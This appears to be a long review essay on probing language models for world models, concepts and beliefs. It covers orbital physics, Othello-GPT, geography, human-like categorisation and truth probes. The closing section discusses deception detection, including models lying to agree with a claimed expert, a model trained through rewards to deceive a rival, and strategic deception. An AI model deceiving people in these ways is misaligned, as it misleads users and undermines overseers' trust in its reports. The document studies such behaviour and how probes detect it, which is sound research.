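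Orbital quantities are continuous, so two predictions are almost never identical. Vafa and colleagues therefore measured the average distance between the predictions for two inputs across 100 datasets of 100 examples each. They did the same for an oracle that fitted simple functions of the true state to the same kind of data. If the transformer had extrapolated as the oracle did, plotting its distances against the oracle's would have given a 45-degree line. The results were far from that line. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in almost the same state.

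The researcher has to supply the theory, so a low score shows only that the model does not extrapolate in Newton's terms. It does not identify the terms the model uses.

### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that the transformer failed because of how its data was represented and how much of the past it could use. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. Each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it, starts out random, so the model has to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001 and far from bin 6,000.

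Liu and colleagues checked this by searching the trained model's embeddings for a direction along which the bins lined up in their true order. The best linear fit had an R² of about 0.86 for each coordinate. The model had a rough map of space, but the details were so scrambled that a circular orbit became four fuzzy clouds of points. Gravity depends on distance, which would be hard to work out from such a map. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could in principle be more accurate in some nonlinear form.

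The map becomes more accurate with more training data but less accurate with more bins. In experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that 1 − R² ≈ 0.52*D*^(−1.15)*V*^(1.33), where *D* is the number of training tokens and *V* is the number of bins. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally accurate.

An alternative is to give the model the coordinates as continuous numbers, which already form a map. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to accumulating errors. Each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, and small errors grow until the planet falls into the sun or flies off into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so the model learned to predict from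 slightly inaccurate positions. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates produced better forecasts than bins at every training set size they tried.

The resulting model still looked closer to Kepler's theory than to Newton's. Its input was 100 earlier positions, and linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the model to two positions, the probes instead recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with about 0.9. Two positions are enough for Newton's theory because they give the planet's location and approximate velocity, which determine where it goes next. The model given 100 positions nevertheless made more accurate forecasts. Liu and colleagues think this is because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

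These results show that a small change in the set-up can affect which theory's quantities a model represents, but they are weaker evidence that the short-history model uses force to make its predictions. Over a short interval Δ*t*, a planet's acceleration is roughly (*r*_next − 2*r*_now + *r*_before)/Δ*t*². So a model that retains the last two positions and predicts the next one well has most of what a linear probe needs to reconstruct the direction and size of the pull, even if the model doesn't use force to make the prediction. This can't fully explain the probe results, because the long-history model also predicts the next position well and its force probes did worse. A better test would be to change the represented force and see whether the planet's predicted position changes to match.

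Every sun in Liu and colleagues' simulated orbits also had the same mass, so the experiment could not show whether the model had learned how force depends on mass. They did not run the inductive bias probe on their new models, so we don't know whether the short-history model would do better than the original at learning forces from a few examples.

### Telling rival theories apart

Kepler's and Newton's theories predict the same path for a lone planet, so correct forecasts of that path cannot show which theory a model has learned. Even when the true answer is known exactly, a researcher needs cases in which the rival theories give different answers. Klein's occupation probes had the same problem, because a probe could tell male surgeons from female nurses by detecting either the job or the gender.

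For example, if a collision knocked the planet onto a new course, a model that computes forces from the last two positions should predict the new path correctly almost at once. A model that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would get the path wrong at first because it would still be using positions from before the collision. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would handle unfamiliar situations better, but did not test this.

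Better forecasts don't always come with better physics. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained several transformers on simulated orbits and then fine-tuned them with 25 force labels per orbit. For a plain transformer, the average cosine similarity between the predicted and true directions of the force was 0.337. It rose to 0.544 when the model worked with positions relative to the star and had an extra training objective that linked its representations of a planet from one moment to the next. That is still far below 1, which would be a perfect match, and the force results come from a single pretraining run.

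Christou and colleagues also tested a version designed to account for the bodies' relative positions and motion. Its position error was less than a third of the basic relative-coordinate model's (0.063 against 0.203), but its planets' angular momentum, which stays constant in a real orbit of this kind, drifted more (0.608 against 0.454).

### The board inside Othello-GPT

Board games allow a similar test, because the moves so far determine the exact position. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board, flipping any line of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known experiment, from 2023, on a small transformer called Othello-GPT. The model learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without seeing the rules or a board. Probes could still recover the board from its activations.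 When the researchers altered the activations to change a disc on this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board instead of the real one. So the model was using the board information, at least when predicting moves.

A probe's accuracy depends on how the researcher labels the board. A linear probe that labelled each square black, white or empty was 74% accurate. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares this with a "floor", the accuracy achievable from simple features of the input. Recording who placed each disc and ignoring every flip gets 80% of squares right, so the probe gave no evidence that the model kept track of flips. But when the labels were "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the viewpoint of the player about to move, a linear probe was 99% accurate, against a floor of 81%. Both sets of labels described the board correctly, but the first used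 terms that the model did not use. *MetaOthello* (2026) reports that the "mine" and "yours" labels also work for models that learned several variants of the rules at once.

Vafa and colleagues' own Othello transformer did less well on the inductive bias probe. Although its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, its R-IB was 0.703 and its D-IB was 0.624. The same network scored 0.708 and 0.843 without any training on Othello. Learning the game had not made the network any more likely to rely on the board when it was given a new task.

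One reason may be that the model groups boards by which moves are legal. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and a model that only has to predict legal moves can do so without telling them apart. D-IB was 0.458 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different legal moves, so the transformer was more likely to confuse boards that allowed the same moves. Here too, two different concepts, the current board and the set of legal moves, lead to the same predictions in the original task.

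I don't think this contradicts the earlier experiments.

A model can store the board and use it to choose moves, yet not use it when learning a new task from only 100 examples. With more training data, Vafa and colleagues' transformer did benefit from having learned the game. It correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a network trained from scratch.

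The choice of training games also matters. The original Othello-GPT was trained on random legal games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) recounts an earlier finding about a version trained on championship games, which would predict a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of that version's moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid. Cao and colleagues found that the random-game version mostly follows the rules, although its probability of making an illegal move rises to 7.1% near the end of a game.

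### Maps of space and time

Probes can read the latitude and longitude of cities from a language model's activations. Part of this success comes from the spelling of the names, which reveals a lot about language and therefore about region. Garg found that short sequences of letters in place names predict the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.61. The published probes for the Llama-2 models did considerably better, closing 63% to 77% of the gap between this spelling baseline and a perfect score. For places within New York City, the baseline was 0.33 and the probes scored 0.22 and 0.36, which is no evidence that the models have learned a map of the city.

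Even a score far above that floor may reflect which words tend to appear together. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) examines static word vectors, which give each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. The names of places farther south have vectors closer to those of words like "dengue" and "australians", and similarity to a single word can correlate with a place's coordinates at up to 0.45.

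*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains how such patterns produce maps. How often two months appear together in text depends on how far apart they are in the year, and the paper proves that this kind of regularity arranges the months in a circle in word-embedding models. Similar regularities can put years along a curve and let a linear probe read cities' coordinates.

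A map that comes from word statistics can still be accurate, and people also learn much of their geography from books. But the probes don't show whether the models use these maps, for example to work out which of two cities is closer to a third.

### What would count as a world model?

Researchers often describe these results as evidence for or against a "world model", without agreeing on what one is. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition. Let *w* be a state of the world, *α*(*w*) the data that the network receives about it, and *f*₁ the part of the network that turns those data into activations. The activations contain a world model if there are simple functions *g* and *φ* such that

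*g*(*f*₁(*α*(*w*))) = *φ*(*w*)

at least approximately, for the states in question. In the orbit example, *w* is a solar system, *α* records the planets' positions, *g* is a linear probe and *φ*(*w*) is the true force. The equation then means that the probe reads the correct force from the activations.

Since this is easy to satisfy in uninteresting ways, Li and colleagues add further conditions:

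- The world model is *learned* if no comparably simple function can read the same thing directly from the input.
- It is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the output. Otherwise, the task itself forces the network to represent it.
- It is *causal* if it helps determine some aspect of the output, which researchers can test by changing it.

Othello-GPT's board does well by these standards, because the probe beats simple readings of the moves and editing the board changes the predictions. Liu and colleagues' force representation lacks a causal test. Li and colleagues think more work is needed to show that language models learn maps, because word statistics already contain a rough map. Whether a map is learned seems to depend on what counts as the input. The word "Nairobi" in a prompt contains little information about latitude, but the millions of sentences the model trained on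 contain a great deal.

This definition covers how a network represents the world at one moment, but not how it represents change. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) sets a stricter standard for systems that predict the effects of actions. It defines a model as faithful if its internal state preserves the full state of the environment, and if the next internal state it predicts matches the one it gets by observing and encoding what actually happens.

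Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three kinds of AI agent on simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. Some agents earned high rewards even though their internal forecasts went wrong within a few steps. Probes of the current state can miss this failure. In one simulation, the researchers kept the representation of the current state perfect and added errors only to the predicted changes. The probes still scored 1 while the rewards fell.

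### Physical concepts drawn as grids

Most physical concepts that people ask language models about have no simulator. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) introduces PhysiCo, a test of 52 concepts from high-school physics, such as gravity, inertia and buoyancy. In the easier part, a model reads an encyclopedia definition with the concept's name removed and chooses the name from four options. In the harder part, it sees three pairs of coloured "before" and "after" grids and chooses the concept they illustrate. For gravity, one pair might show an apple falling from a tree.

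GPT-3.5 identified 97.3% of the definitions but only 24.4% of the grids in the main test set, about the same as guessing. The best model on those grids, o3-mini, scored 46.5%, and people scored 89.5%. These results date from February 2025, and the newest models in the comparison were o1, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. Models have improved so much since then that the gap of about 40 points is not a reliable measure of current ones.

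It is also unclear how much of the gap came from misunderstanding physics. GPT-4o could usually describe the objects in the grids and how they changed, with 86.7% accuracy on a sample, so misreading the grids was not the main problem. But DeepSeek-R1 scored 29.5% on the main test set and 55.0% on a second set adapted from existing abstract puzzles. The researchers found that it tended to look for an exact rule that would turn each "before" into its "after". The puzzles have such rules, but most of the drawings made for the main set do not.

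PhysiCo's answer key also differs from the one for orbits. The laws of physics determine the force on a simulated planet, but whether a coloured square moving down a grid stands for gravity depends on what the person who drew it had in mind and on whether other people see it the same way. On part of the puzzle set, participants thought in 10.4% of cases that none of the four options fitted.

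## Do models sort everyday things as people do?

*Centaur* (2024) trained a language model on records of psychology experiments. Its examples include two trials from an experiment in which a participant had to pick the odd one out of three things. Given a ladle, a water bottle and a pug, the participant chose the pug. Given an oar, a mug and some macaroni, the participant chose the oar, though one could argue for the macaroni because it is the only food.

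No measurement could show that the oar was the wrong choice, so researchers who study how models sort animals, plants and tools usually compare the models' choices with people's. This is a sensible way to test whether a model sorts things as people do, but it is less reliable for testing whether the model is correct, because people can be wrong, as they were when they classed whales as fish.

### The odd one out of three

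The objects in these trials come from THINGS, a collection of photographs of 1,854 everyday objects. There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three of them, and psychologists have collected about 4.7 million human judgements. The third object supplies a context for comparing the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which belong together if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

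People often disagree, so even the best possible predictor would often fail to match an individual's choice. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that such a predictor would match 67.7% of choices, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Other estimates of this maximum are within about one percentage point.

*Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (E, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts pictures and text, on 453,642 triplets. The models matched people in 37% to 41% of cases when they answered immediately and in 52% to 55% when they reasoned step by step before answering. So a model can look barely better than chance or fairly similar to people, depending on whether researchers have it reason first.

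The researchers then trained the models on human choices together with a reason for each one. To find the reasons, they used an existing analysis that gives every object *i* a list of 66 weights, *w*ᵢ, for properties such as being metallic. The predicted probability that people keep *i* and *j* together and reject *k* is

*p*(*i*, *j*) = exp(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) / [exp(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) + exp(*w*ᵢ · *w*ₖ) + exp(*w*ⱼ · *w*ₖ)]

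E and colleagues deleted each property in turn to see which removal changed this probability most, and treated that property as the reason for the choice. A language model turned that reason into a written explanation. After training, agreement rose to 56–57%. But when they told an untrained model which property had mattered, its agreement fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. Perhaps the model couldn't use the hint. Many choices may also depend on several properties at once, which this method ignores.

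*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) uses an easier target, the most common human choice on each of 500 triplets. That choice is about 86% repeatable. Ten of the 23 closed models in the study, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with people more often than the best image encoder did. (An image encoder turns pictures into activations but does not answer questions.) None of the seven small open models beat 39%, the score from always naming the same position. But these models had to answer in at most 40 tokens, and the Qwen3-VL results suggest that some might have done better with room to reason.

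### Correlating two similarity matrices

Researchers also compare the overall pattern of similarities. They build two similarity matrices, one for people and one for the model. Each matrix is a table of numbers showing how similar each pair of objects is. They then list the numbers from both tables in the same order and correlate the two lists. In this invented example, four objects make six pairs, with similarity rated from 0 to 10.

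| Pair | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| robin, penguin | 8 | 9 |
| robin, tulip | 4 | 3 |
| penguin, tulip | 3 | 4 |
| tulip, hammer | 2 | 1 |
| robin, hammer | 1 | 0 |
| penguin, hammer | 0 | 2 |

If *p* stands for people's ratings, *m* for the model's, and a bar for an average, the Pearson correlation is

*r* = Σ(*p* − *p̄*)(*m* − *m̄*) / √[Σ(*p* − *p̄*)² × Σ(*m* − *m̄*)²] = 41 / √(40 × 50.8) = 0.91

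Much of this correlation comes from one pair, the robin and the penguin. Without that pair, it falls to 0.60, because the model gets the order of the other pairs only roughly right. A model can therefore achieve a high correlation by doing little more than grouping birds with birds. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the pairs, is less sensitive to a single extreme value and is 0.77 here.

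Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, compared models with people in this way and examined the properties behind their choices. They collected 4.7 million odd-one-out choices each from GPT-3.5, given descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, given photographs. From each set of choices they derived 66 properties, using the same method psychologists had used on people. A simple classifier then used each object's weights on these properties to place it in one of 18 categories, such as food or vehicles. It was right for 83% of objects with GPT-3.5's weights, 78% with Gemini's and 87% with people's.

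The properties overlapped less. Each model had 66, and 31 of GPT-3.5's and 42 of Gemini's correlated above 0.4 with a human property. People's choices depended on some visual properties, such as being red or tubular, that had no clear counterpart in the models. The models had separate properties for vegetables, headwear and frozen treats. GPT-3.5 had little basis for sorting by colour, because its descriptions mostly didn't mention it. Both models are now several generations old.

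Some networks cannot answer questions, so researchers have to infer their choices from activations. Given three objects, *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) pairs the two whose activations have the largest dot product and counts the third as the odd one out. Du and colleagues compared this sort of measurement with asking the model directly, using 48 objects and models that allow both. For Qwen2-VL, the similarity matrix based on the model's answers correlated with people's at 0.70, while the one based on its activations correlated at 0.42. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 0.51 and 0.49. A poor match between activations and human judgements is therefore weak evidence that the model would answer differently from people.

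### Typical birds and the smell of flowers

People consider some members of a category better examples than others. A robin, for instance, seems a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested more than 40 language models for the same pattern, using 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic studies of the 1970s.

They first used the k-means algorithm to group the items by how close their embeddings were, and compared the groups with the human categories. Their measure, adjusted mutual information, is about 0 for a chance match and 1 for a perfect one. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, which has only 340 million parameters, reached 0.60.

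To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated the results with people's typicality ratings. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The researchers conclude that models capture the boundaries of categories but miss much of their internal structure.

The evidence that models draw category boundaries as people do is stronger than the evidence about typicality. Most of the typicality figures come from the input layer, where each token has a fixed embedding that the model has not yet combined with context. The layers that separated categories best did even worse on typicality, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the whole result. But nobody asked the models whether a penguin is a typical bird, and the method couldn't be used on closed models such as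 GPT-5 and Claude because their embeddings are not public.

Shani and colleagues also argue that models group things more efficiently than people do. They score a grouping by

*L* = *I*(*X*; *C*) + *β* × (average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group)

where *I*(*X*; *C*) is how much the group reveals about which item is in it, *β* sets the balance between the two terms, and a lower score is better. The models' groups always scored better than the human categories. This is less surprising than it sounds, because k-means works by making those distances small, whereas people form categories for many other purposes.

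Researchers can also ask people and models to list an object's features, such as "has feathers" and "can fly", and treat objects that share many features as similar. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) compared feature lists, odd-one-out choices and direct similarity ratings. Similarities from a language model's feature lists accounted for 89% of the variation in people's pairwise ratings, while similarities from its odd-one-out choices accounted for 69%. People's results were more consistent across the tasks than the model's. The model dates from 2023, but the comparison shows why a model that agrees with people on one task may not agree with them on another.

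Agreement also depends on the kind of feature. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,442 words. The models rated general features, such as how pleasant or concrete a thing is, and how much people experience it through each of six senses or through actions with each of five parts of the body. For each feature, the researchers checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

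| Kind of feature | Comparisons | No evidence that the model agreed less well |
|---|---|---|
| General | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Motor | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 achieved all six of the sensory and motor successes. It also improved on GPT-3.5 most for features closely linked to vision. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on images helped, which may be true, but the two models differ in many other ways. The pattern was weaker between PaLM and Gemini, where a feature's link to vision accounted for 26% of the variation in improvement, compared with 70% between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

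People's ratings are the right standard for questions like these. How strongly people experience a flower through smell is a fact about people, so a model that gives a different answer is wrong, much as it would be if it misdescribed a social norm. People's ratings can't settle some other questions about flowers, such as which ones are related.

### What makes something a mop

Tools and other artefacts fall between physical and social concepts. An object's ability to soak up water is physical, but whether it is a mop also seems to depend on why somebody made it and how people use it. In *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in LLMs*, Musker and Pavlick (2024) gave language models an experiment on this question that psychologists had designed for people in 2004.

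In the basic story, Jane wants to wipe up a spill, so she ties a bundle of thick cloth to a four-foot stick. Later John finds the object and presses the cloth against another spill. Other versions each change either the object's history, its physical structure, John's goal or his action. In one, the bundle is made of plastic bags. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate it was to call the object a mop, how well the story illustrated a mop's function, and how likely it was that John wiped up the water. There were similar stories about a pencil and a whistle.

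The theory behind the experiment, called HIPE, holds that history matters mainly because it shapes the object's structure, and that a goal matters mainly because it leads to an action. Once the story has described the structure and the action, changing the history or the goal should therefore make less difference. For the question about the name, these changes lowered the average ratings as follows:

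| What changed | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| History | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Goal | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Structure | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Action | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Across all three questions, GPT-4's pattern of differences had a Spearman correlation of 0.92 with people's. GPT-3's was 0.67, rising to 0.81 with yes-or-no answers, but other ways of presenting the stories gave much lower correlations. Falcon-40B, an open model, did fairly well until a second experiment changed the history and the goal together. Its ratings should then have fallen further than they did with either change alone, but they did not.

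Musker and Pavlick are cautious about GPT-4's success. Psychologists had assumed that people pass this test because they have experience of handling objects, but GPT-4 passed it without that experience. So the test may not show what sort of understanding produces the answers, in models or in people. It also covers only three objects, and the 2004 paper may have been in GPT-4's training data.

People can be wrong about a particular artefact. A museum might label a blade a spearhead until wear marks show that its owners used it as a knife. But if everyone knows an object's form, use and history, and they all call it a mop, it is hard to see what further discovery could prove them wrong.

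### When biology overrules people

Animals are different. Musker and Pavlick cite a well-known finding that people still consider a raccoon a raccoon after surgery has made it look and act like a skunk. People evidently think the category depends on something beneath the surface, so they can all be mistaken about it. In 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a fee for inspecting fish oil applied to whale oil, and it found that a whale was a fish. Biologists now class whales as mammals because of their ancestry and anatomy, regardless of public opinion.

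One of the 1970s studies that Shani and colleagues used, for example, lists the bat as an atypical *bird*. A model that correctly grouped bats with other mammals would agree slightly less with the human categories. For natural kinds such as animals and chemical substances, human judgement is often good evidence about the correct answer, but it can be shown wrong by biology or chemistry.

Experts' categories need checking too. *COPEN* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) scored language models against a hierarchy of 446 concepts that experts had compiled from online databases. One database had placed "Person" under "Animal". The researchers called this reasonable but inconvenient, and moved "Person" to the top level. A model that groups people with other mammals disagrees with the revised hierarchy but makes no biological mistake.

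When the correct answer doesn't depend on a vote, researchers can measure a model's accuracy and its resemblance to people separately. Athreya and Malladi did this with 80 black silhouettes of things like bears and bicycles. Ten people had identified about 72% of them correctly, and 34 of the 45 models did better. They then measured whether each model failed on the same pictures as people. They corrected for accuracy, because two observers who are each right 95% of the time will be right or wrong together on 90.5% of pictures even if their errors are unrelated. Only four of the 34 models matched people's errors as closely as people match one another's. The other 30 named silhouettes more accurately than people but found different ones difficult, which is hardly a defect in their concepts of the objects shown.

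The inferences a model draws from a grouping can show whether the grouping is an error or a different but useful way to sort things. A model that groups whales with sharks is mistaken if it infers that whales have gills, but if it infers only that both live in the sea, the grouping is sound and would suit a sailor. Similarly, a botanist counts a squash as a fruit and a cook counts it as a vegetable, and neither is wrong unless the cook denies that it grows from a flower.

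Odd-one-out scores cannot separate a model's errors from choices that are different but acceptable, because the task doesn't specify in what respect the objects should be alike. Du and colleagues found cases where people seemed to choose by colour and a model by what the objects were for. The model's choice is an error if the goal is to predict what shoppers will look for on the same shelf, but for other purposes it may be as good as the human choice. The best Qwen3-VL score is about 12 points below the human ceiling, and an unknown part of that gap comes from choices that aren't wrong.

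## Can a probe find a model's concepts of truth and deception?

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that the shop closes at six. Anyone can check whether that is true by reading the sign on the door. But researchers looking for truth inside a model usually want to know whether the model took the statement to be true, and the sign doesn't show that. If they label the statement using the sign, the label may be correct about the shop's hours and still misrepresent what the chatbot took to be true.

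Deception is even further from physical concepts like mass. Suppose the shop closes at five today and the chatbot answers, "We usually close at six." The chatbot has said nothing false, but whether it has deceived the customer depends on what it took to be true and what it was trying to make the customer believe. It also depends on what customers may reasonably expect from such an answer, which is a social question and partly a moral one.

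Researchers use these words differently. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) uses "lie" for any falsehood, without attributing intent to the model. Most of the studies below call a statement a lie only if the model believes it is false. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate information to create a belief the model itself considers false. A probe for falsehoods may therefore miss lies that happen to be true, and a probe for lies would miss the remark about usual closing times.

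### Training a probe on labelled sentences

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested a method, published that year by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, that trains a probe on statements labelled true or false, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." Using activations from LLaMA 30b, probes trained on other topics classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts correctly. Similar probes classified only 37% to 41% of negated facts correctly, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun," which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53% to 60%.

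The probes had apparently learned something that accompanies truth in affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann list many candidates, including "true and contains no negation", "true and easy to verify online" and "accepted by the scientific community". These are nuisance attributes, like gender in the occupation probes, but they are unusually hard to remove because researchers need training sentences that they can label with confidence. That excludes "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices", and mostly leaves sentences about which textbooks and common opinion are correct.

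Even a perfectly accurate probe might not reveal what a model believes, because the model may not use the information the probe reads. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a man whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. The man can predict the market perfectly by reversing the tips, but his uncle doesn't believe those predictions or invest according to them.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. The researcher writes each statement in an affirmative form *x*⁺ and a negated form *x*⁻, and records the model's activations for both. Next, the researcher subtracts the average for all affirmative sentences from the affirmative activations,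 does the same for the negated ones, and rescales both sets. This is meant to hide which sentence contains the "not". Finally, the researcher trains a probe *p*, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1, to minimise the average over all pairs of

*L* = [1 − *p*(*x*⁺) − *p*(*x*⁻)]² + [min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}]²

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1. A probe that always answered 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term penalises it, giving a loss of 0 + 0.5² = 0.25. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.4 give a loss of 0.16, and outputs of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe towards extreme outputs even when the model is unsure, so, as Levinstein and Herrmann point out, we can't interpret them as the model's degrees of confidence.

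The loss is not defined in terms of truth, and many features besides truth flip when a sentence is negated. The table gives the outputs of three imaginary probes for each affirmative sentence and its negation.

| Affirmative sentence | Truth | Popular belief | Absence of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth orbits the Sun. | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
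| Alan Turing invented the power loom. | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Average loss** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three probes have a perfect score. So would a probe for falsehood, which swaps every 1 and 0 in the "Truth" column.

Burns and colleagues thought that few other features in a model would have this structure. In their early tests, as Levinstein and Herrmann recount, CCS was often more than 80% accurate and slightly outperformed the models' own answers. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations, the loss was close to zero and the accuracy was between 50% and 57%. (The minimum is 50%, because a researcher can always swap "true" and "false" if that works better.) In the last layer, the average output was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, although about half of each were true. The probe had learned to detect the "not",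 despite the step meant to hide it. That step subtracts averages, which removes only the average difference between the two kinds of sentence, and this probe had a hidden layer that could use other differences.

Levinstein and Herrmann accept that better preparation of the data might fix this particular failure. Their conceptual objection is that it would leave other features that fit equally well. For any property *P*, such as being widely believed, the rules of probability guarantee that

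Pr(*x* and *P*) + Pr(not *x*, or not *P*) = 1

so a probe for "true and widely believed" can be just as coherent as one for "true". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features can satisfy the CCS loss, and ran experiments in which the method found some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which tries to repair the method, traces the problem to an assumption. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the paired sentences, their wording, and takes for granted that the next most prominent one is knowledge.

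In an online post, Hänni describes CCS as a search for a concept by the relations it satisfies, and suggests adding other rules of logic and probability. For example, if the probe accepts "A" and "A implies B", it should accept "B". This would eliminate the probe for "not", and probably the one for popular belief too, since people hold many inconsistent beliefs. But the beliefs of a consistent astronomer who thought that the Sun circled the Earth would satisfy every rule of logic. Hänni recognises that unintended meanings can fit the relations, and hopes to exclude the convoluted ones by searching only among features that the model has learned. That may not exclude beliefs like the astronomer's, because learning what different kinds of people would accept helps a model predict the text they write.

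### Do truth directions generalise?

Later work has explained some of the failures on negated sentences. In 2024, Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler found that a direction learned from affirmative sentences alone mixes a general truth direction with one that depends on whether the sentence is negated. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences separates the two. Results also depend on which layer is probed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on the simplest facts were almost perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards, but got nearly all the negated versions backwards in layers 4 to 10. In the middle layers they handled both. The choice of layer can't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they probed the last layers of their model.

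*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of truths: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts within fiction, and ethics. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of these worked well on the other four, but did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on two kinds of lying. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest.

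A probe trained on every category at once did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, so a probe's failure to transfer doesn't show that the general direction is missing. That seems right, but this probe was tested only on categories it had been trained on, and Ying and colleagues warn that it might still miss a new kind of deception.

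It is also unclear whether the model uses the general direction. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of the specialised directions increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones by an average of 0.05 in log-probability, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be useful for monitoring a model but not for controlling it.

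The ethical statements raise another doubt about what these probes measure. "I told the jury the correct information" counts as true in this dataset because people generally recognise the behaviour as ethical, not because it reports an actual trial. If a probe for facts also separates good behaviour from bad, it may be responding to something broader than truth, such as what people generally endorse, but the experiment doesn't show whether it is.

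*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how easily a truth probe can be ambiguous. In one game, the prompt gives the model a secret digit, 0 or 1, and the model should tell an ally the true digit and a rival the other one. If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true digit and the expected answer are always the same, so the data can't show which one the probe has learned.

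In conversations with rivals, truth and the expected answer are always opposite. In a Gemma model that had learned through rewards to give rivals the wrong digit every time, the probe's AUROC for truth was 0.006. The same scores give an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer, so the low figure does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth on the same activations, but they had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt stated the digit, they may have detected only a stored copy of it. Jayabahu therefore claims that the digit was still recoverable, and makes no claim about what the model believed.

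### Error, role-play or deception?

To test a deception probe, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that they don't yet have enough of them. They are mainly concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. If the chatbot gives a false closing time, there are several possible explanations:

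| Explanation | Does the model believe what it says? | Is it trying to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | Yes | No |
| Learned reflex | Unclear | No |
| Instructed role-play | Unclear | Unclear |
| Strategic deception | No | Yes |

The words on the screen could be the same in all four cases.

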